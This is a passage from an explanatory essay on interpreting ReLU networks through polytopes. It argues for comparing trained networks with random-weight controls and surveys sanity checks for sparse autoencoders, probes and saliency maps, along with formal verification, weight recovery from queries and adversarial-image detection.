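A statistic that can differ between trained and random networks is more useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that a measure of boundary density exceeds some threshold in 95 percent of trained networks and 50 percent of random ones. Exceeding the threshold then favours learned structure by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which moves even odds to a probability of 1.9/2.9, or about 66 percent. A result below the threshold has a ratio of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which is stronger evidence in the opposite direction.

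Five measures like this that all exceeded their thresholds would raise the odds to about 25 to 1, but only if they were independent. Measures of the same partition are often dependent, such as the number of regions in a fixed window and their average area.

Researchers usually know whether a network is trained, and want to know whether training produced a particular pattern, such as the extra boundaries between malignant and benign samples. The same reasoning applies, but the alternative explanation is now that the pattern comes from the architecture, the data or the way of measuring.

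Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and urged researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that could fail. The claim that a ReLU network has polytopes cannot fail, because every ReLU network has them, but measurements could refute the claim that segments between classes cross more boundaries than the positions of the samples would predict.

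### True, complete, and possibly in the wrong units

Someone who says that polytopes describe a network may mean that the description is true, that it is complete, or that its units match what the network learned.

The description is true because the network applies one affine formula on each polytope. It is complete because a list of all the polytopes and their formulas gives the output for every input. The table of seven pieces for the three-neuron example is such a list, and anyone could write a similar one for random weights. The description is therefore also true and complete at random initialisation, and only the claim about units depends on training.

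A description can be complete but divide its subject into the wrong units. A list of pixel brightnesses completely describes a photograph of a dog, but no single pixel represents the dog. A network's partition into polytopes can even include boundaries that don't affect the output. For example, adding a first-layer neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero splits every region its boundary crosses but leaves the network's function unchanged.

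In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar gap, between reproducing activations and finding the units that produced them. They made artificial activations by adding up known directions, about 20 at a time, from a set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to find the directions. When some directions were active far more often than others, all four kinds reproduced about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43 percent. So an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well without finding the units that produced them. Similarly, a polytope description reproduces a network's output perfectly, but that doesn't establish whether polytopes are the right units.

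### Three replies to the objection

Random networks have directions and neurons too. A layer of 100 neurons has a 100-dimensional activation space, containing every direction, both before and after training. Finding directions therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as finding polytopes does, so Nanda's remark is no reason to prefer feature directions. Supporters of either view have to show that particular directions or groups of polytopes have a meaning in a trained network that they lack in a comparable random one.

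Some work on single dimensions has mostly passed this test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in the raw dimensions of language models and, as a control, repeats the search in models with random weights. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The random models scored above chance because words with similar starting vectors stay similar when they pass through random layers. Of 175 features, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in the random version of Mistral 7B. A search without predefined features found only one candidate in the random models, and it responded to tokens including "widely", "itched" and "installed". The control used only one set of random weights per model.

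Another reply is that polytopes may still be the right way to describe what a network has learned, even though every ReLU network has them. We use latitude and longitude to say where cities are, although they apply to empty ocean too. Özkan and Hirsch's finding about tumour samples concerns where training puts the boundaries between polytopes, and the experiments with frozen gates show that it matters which gates are open for which images.

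This reply shows that polytopes can express learned facts, but not that they express them better than other terms would. One could describe at least part of the change in the tumour networks without polytopes, by saying that later layers became more sensitive to differences between classes and less sensitive to differences within them. Nanda's standard requires a comparison, but the experiments on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did not test whether polytopes predict a network's behaviour better than feature directions do.

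The third reply is that Black and colleagues made specific predictions and did not rely on the mere existence of polytopes. Two of the patterns they found were absent from an untrained InceptionV1. This is the right kind of evidence, although the untrained network was a weak control.

### Random baselines for other methods

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases in which a method produces a plausible explanation of a neural network with random weights.

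An early case involved saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that such maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. The simplest saliency map shows how much a class's score changes with each pixel. In a ReLU network, these rates of change are the slopes of the affine formula on the image's polytope. They form the "template" that Balestriero and Baraniuk describe, so anyone who sees a meaningful shape in a template should compare it with templates from random weights.

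A similar problem affects probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict some property from a network's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. In a second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. The vectors that represent individual words already contain much of this information, so a probe can succeed even if the layers between those vectors and the probe have learned nothing.

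#### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, another language model described when the feature was active, then used that description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated it.

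The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also tried a control in which a word received a new random vector every time it occurred, and the control's scores were close to chance.

The last control suggests why random transformers score so well. In an ordinary random transformer, the word "trainers" starts as the same vector each time it appears, and the random layers preserve some of that vector. An autoencoder can find a direction for it, and "active on the word *trainers*" is then an accurate description. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers".

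Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but generally stayed lower in the random models. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only the trained version had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

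The clusters of spline codes in GPT-2 have no control. The same measure could provide one by comparing the spread of tokens in clusters from a trained model and a random model. A random model might well produce the cluster of decimal points too, since these are all the same or very similar tokens.

#### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found another measure that separates trained from random models. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights, and checked whether each feature reappeared in the other runs. In trained GPT-2, 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. When they repeated the procedure on a random GPT-2, the share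 of stable features fell sharply, even though descriptions of its features could still score highly.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Across several tests on trained models, these autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without changing others.

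The partly random autoencoders differed widely in how random they were, though. In the version that came closest, each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so training could determine up to 36 percent of its squared length. When the directions were fixed, the autoencoder reproduced 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained one. These experiments mainly test how much an autoencoder's own training adds. They provide little evidence about what the language models learned, because the activations all came from trained models.

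*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares individual features with their values at the start of training. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to imitate one layer of a model. In one type of transcoder, features that matched one of the model's own neurons typically ended training at right angles to their starting directions. The other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity near zero. The paper takes this as a sign that these features are less important and somewhat arbitrary.

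One could measure how far each neuron's wall has turned in the same way, but the result would be harder to interpret because a trained network can still use a wall that has not moved. Training can adjust the later weights to make use of it, as happens in lazy training and the frozen-gate experiments.

#### Groups of neurons in tiny networks

Random networks do not always look simpler than trained ones. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) studies very small networks that decide which quadrant of the plane a point is in. Bleher suppresses a group of neurons together and records which others change significantly. The linked groups form a directed simplicial complex, a kind of network diagram in which one link can join several neurons. A complex of dimension four contains at least one linked group of five neurons.

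Bleher concludes that neither the size nor the dimension of a complex shows that training produced it. The trained networks had up to 365 linked groups and reached dimension four, while networks Bleher designed by hand for the same task had at most 23 groups and reached only dimension two. Untrained networks gave complexes about as large as the trained ones, so this difference does not show that training builds complicated joint representations. For one of the two architectures, five of twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant.

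Four of the eight complexes from trained networks reached dimension four, compared with three of the 24 from untrained networks. This gives a rough likelihood ratio of (4/8)/(3/24) = 4, so a complex reaching dimension four would be some evidence of training. But the estimate comes from only two trained networks and could easily change with more.

### What a fair control has to match

Comparing a trained network with its own starting weights, the obvious control, mixes two effects, because training changes both the size and the arrangement of the weights and biases. The formula for the expected number of switches shows that size alone can alter the partition. Suppose first-layer neurons with one input t have He scaling and biases with an initial standard deviation of 0.001. If training raises this to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the expected number of switches per unit length at t = 1 rises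 about a hundredfold. The network would appear to have learned to place boundaries there, although any random network with biases of that size would have them too.

Heap and colleagues dealt with this by replacing each trained weight matrix with random weights that had the same mean and variance. The resulting models resembled the trained ones more than the models at initialization did, most clearly in the size of the autoencoder's activations for larger models.

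Even when its weights are matched to those of a trained network, a random network may turn off most of its neurons or, like the untrained InceptionV1, give similar activations for every input. Researchers can check for this by comparing the share of active neurons and the typical distance between activations in the two networks.

A control can also match the trained network too closely. A control with the same average activation for each class would copy part of what the network learned about classes, and could hide a real effect. Ideally, a control shares everything with the trained network except what the researcher claims the network learned.

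*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of control. Some of them would answer different questions about polytopes:

| Control | What stays the same | What a difference from the trained network would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The original starting weights | Architecture and initial scale | Training changed the partition, perhaps only through the size of the weights and biases |
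| New random weights of the trained size | Architecture and scale after training | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| A random rotation of one layer's activations around their average | Distances and angles between the activations | The later boundaries are in particular places relative to the data |
| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and training method | The effect depends on the real labels |

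The rotation would be especially useful for studying the density of boundaries between classes. A trained network often places activations from different classes far apart, so its codes may differ between classes no matter where the boundaries lie. Rotating the activations before passing them to the next layer keeps the classes equally far apart but changes where they lie relative to the boundaries. If the difference in density persisted across many rotations, it would come from the arrangement of the activations rather than the placement of the boundaries.

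The number of controls matters as well. If T is some measurement on the trained network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of controls with a value of at least T) / (1 + number of controls).

With a single control, p cannot be lower than 1/2. With 20 controls it can reach 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it can reach 0.0099. The p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ for InceptionV1 comes from comparing pairs of images within one trained network, so it does not overcome this limit. More images would make that comparison more precise, but would not show how much the difference varies between random networks.

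### Uses that do not depend on learning

Polytopes can explain exactly what a network does near a given input, whether its weights are trained or random. In the example with seven pieces, the output at (1, 1) follows the formula 1.4x − 2.6y + 5.4, so raising y by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.26. This remains exact until y reaches about 1.53, where neuron α switches off and the slope for y changes from −2.6 to −0.7. The formula shows how the output depends on the input, but not whether this dependence makes sense.

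Formal verification means proving that a network behaves in a certain way for every input in some range. In the network with a bent boundary, suppose x₁ is between 0.15 and 0.25 and x₂ is between 0.25 and 0.35. All these inputs lie in one polytope, where the output is 1 − x₁ − x₂, so the output must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

A larger range may contain too many polytopes to check one by one. Instead, a solver can give each neuron a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's pre-activation z is always between −M and M, its output v has to satisfy

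v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ Ma and v ≤ z + M(1 − a).

When a is 1, these inequalities force v to equal z. When a is 0, they force v to be 0 and z to be at most 0. The solver then searches for an input that breaks the desired rule. If it proves none exists, the rule holds for every polytope in the range, however the weights were set.

Someone who can query a network but not inspect it can also use the boundaries to recover its weights. In the three-neuron example, the formulas on either side of the line y = 5/3 are 1.4x + 0.4y + 0.4 and 1.4x − 2.6y + 5.4. A person could find both by measuring how the output changes between nearby inputs. Their difference is 3y − 5, which is the pre-activation of neuron γ. In general, this recovers the weights and bias only up to a common factor, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Deeper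 layers take more work because their boundaries bend. The method also works on random networks, and someone who copied a network this way would still have to find out what the weights mean.

### Detecting adversarial images

Polytopes can be used to detect adversarial images only if the regions containing ordinary images differ recognisably from those containing attacked images, and the proof doesn't guarantee this. The dissertation *Cracking open the black box* reports that the geometry of the regions contains signals that distinguish original images from adversarial ones. It also develops ways to obtain this information without listing the regions, which makes the approach practical for large networks.

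A signal like this could have several causes. An attacker often stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so many adversarial images lie close to a decision boundary, as they would if the classifier were random. Almost any alteration also makes an image less typical of the data. To separate these effects from a response to the attack itself, one could compare attacked images with images altered by random noise of the same size, and with unaltered images equally close to a decision boundary.

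For someone who only wants a working detector, why it works matters less than whether it catches new attacks without rejecting too many ordinary images. But why it works affects how long it will keep working. If the detector responds only to how close images are to a decision boundary, an attacker can evade it by pushing them further into the wrong class.
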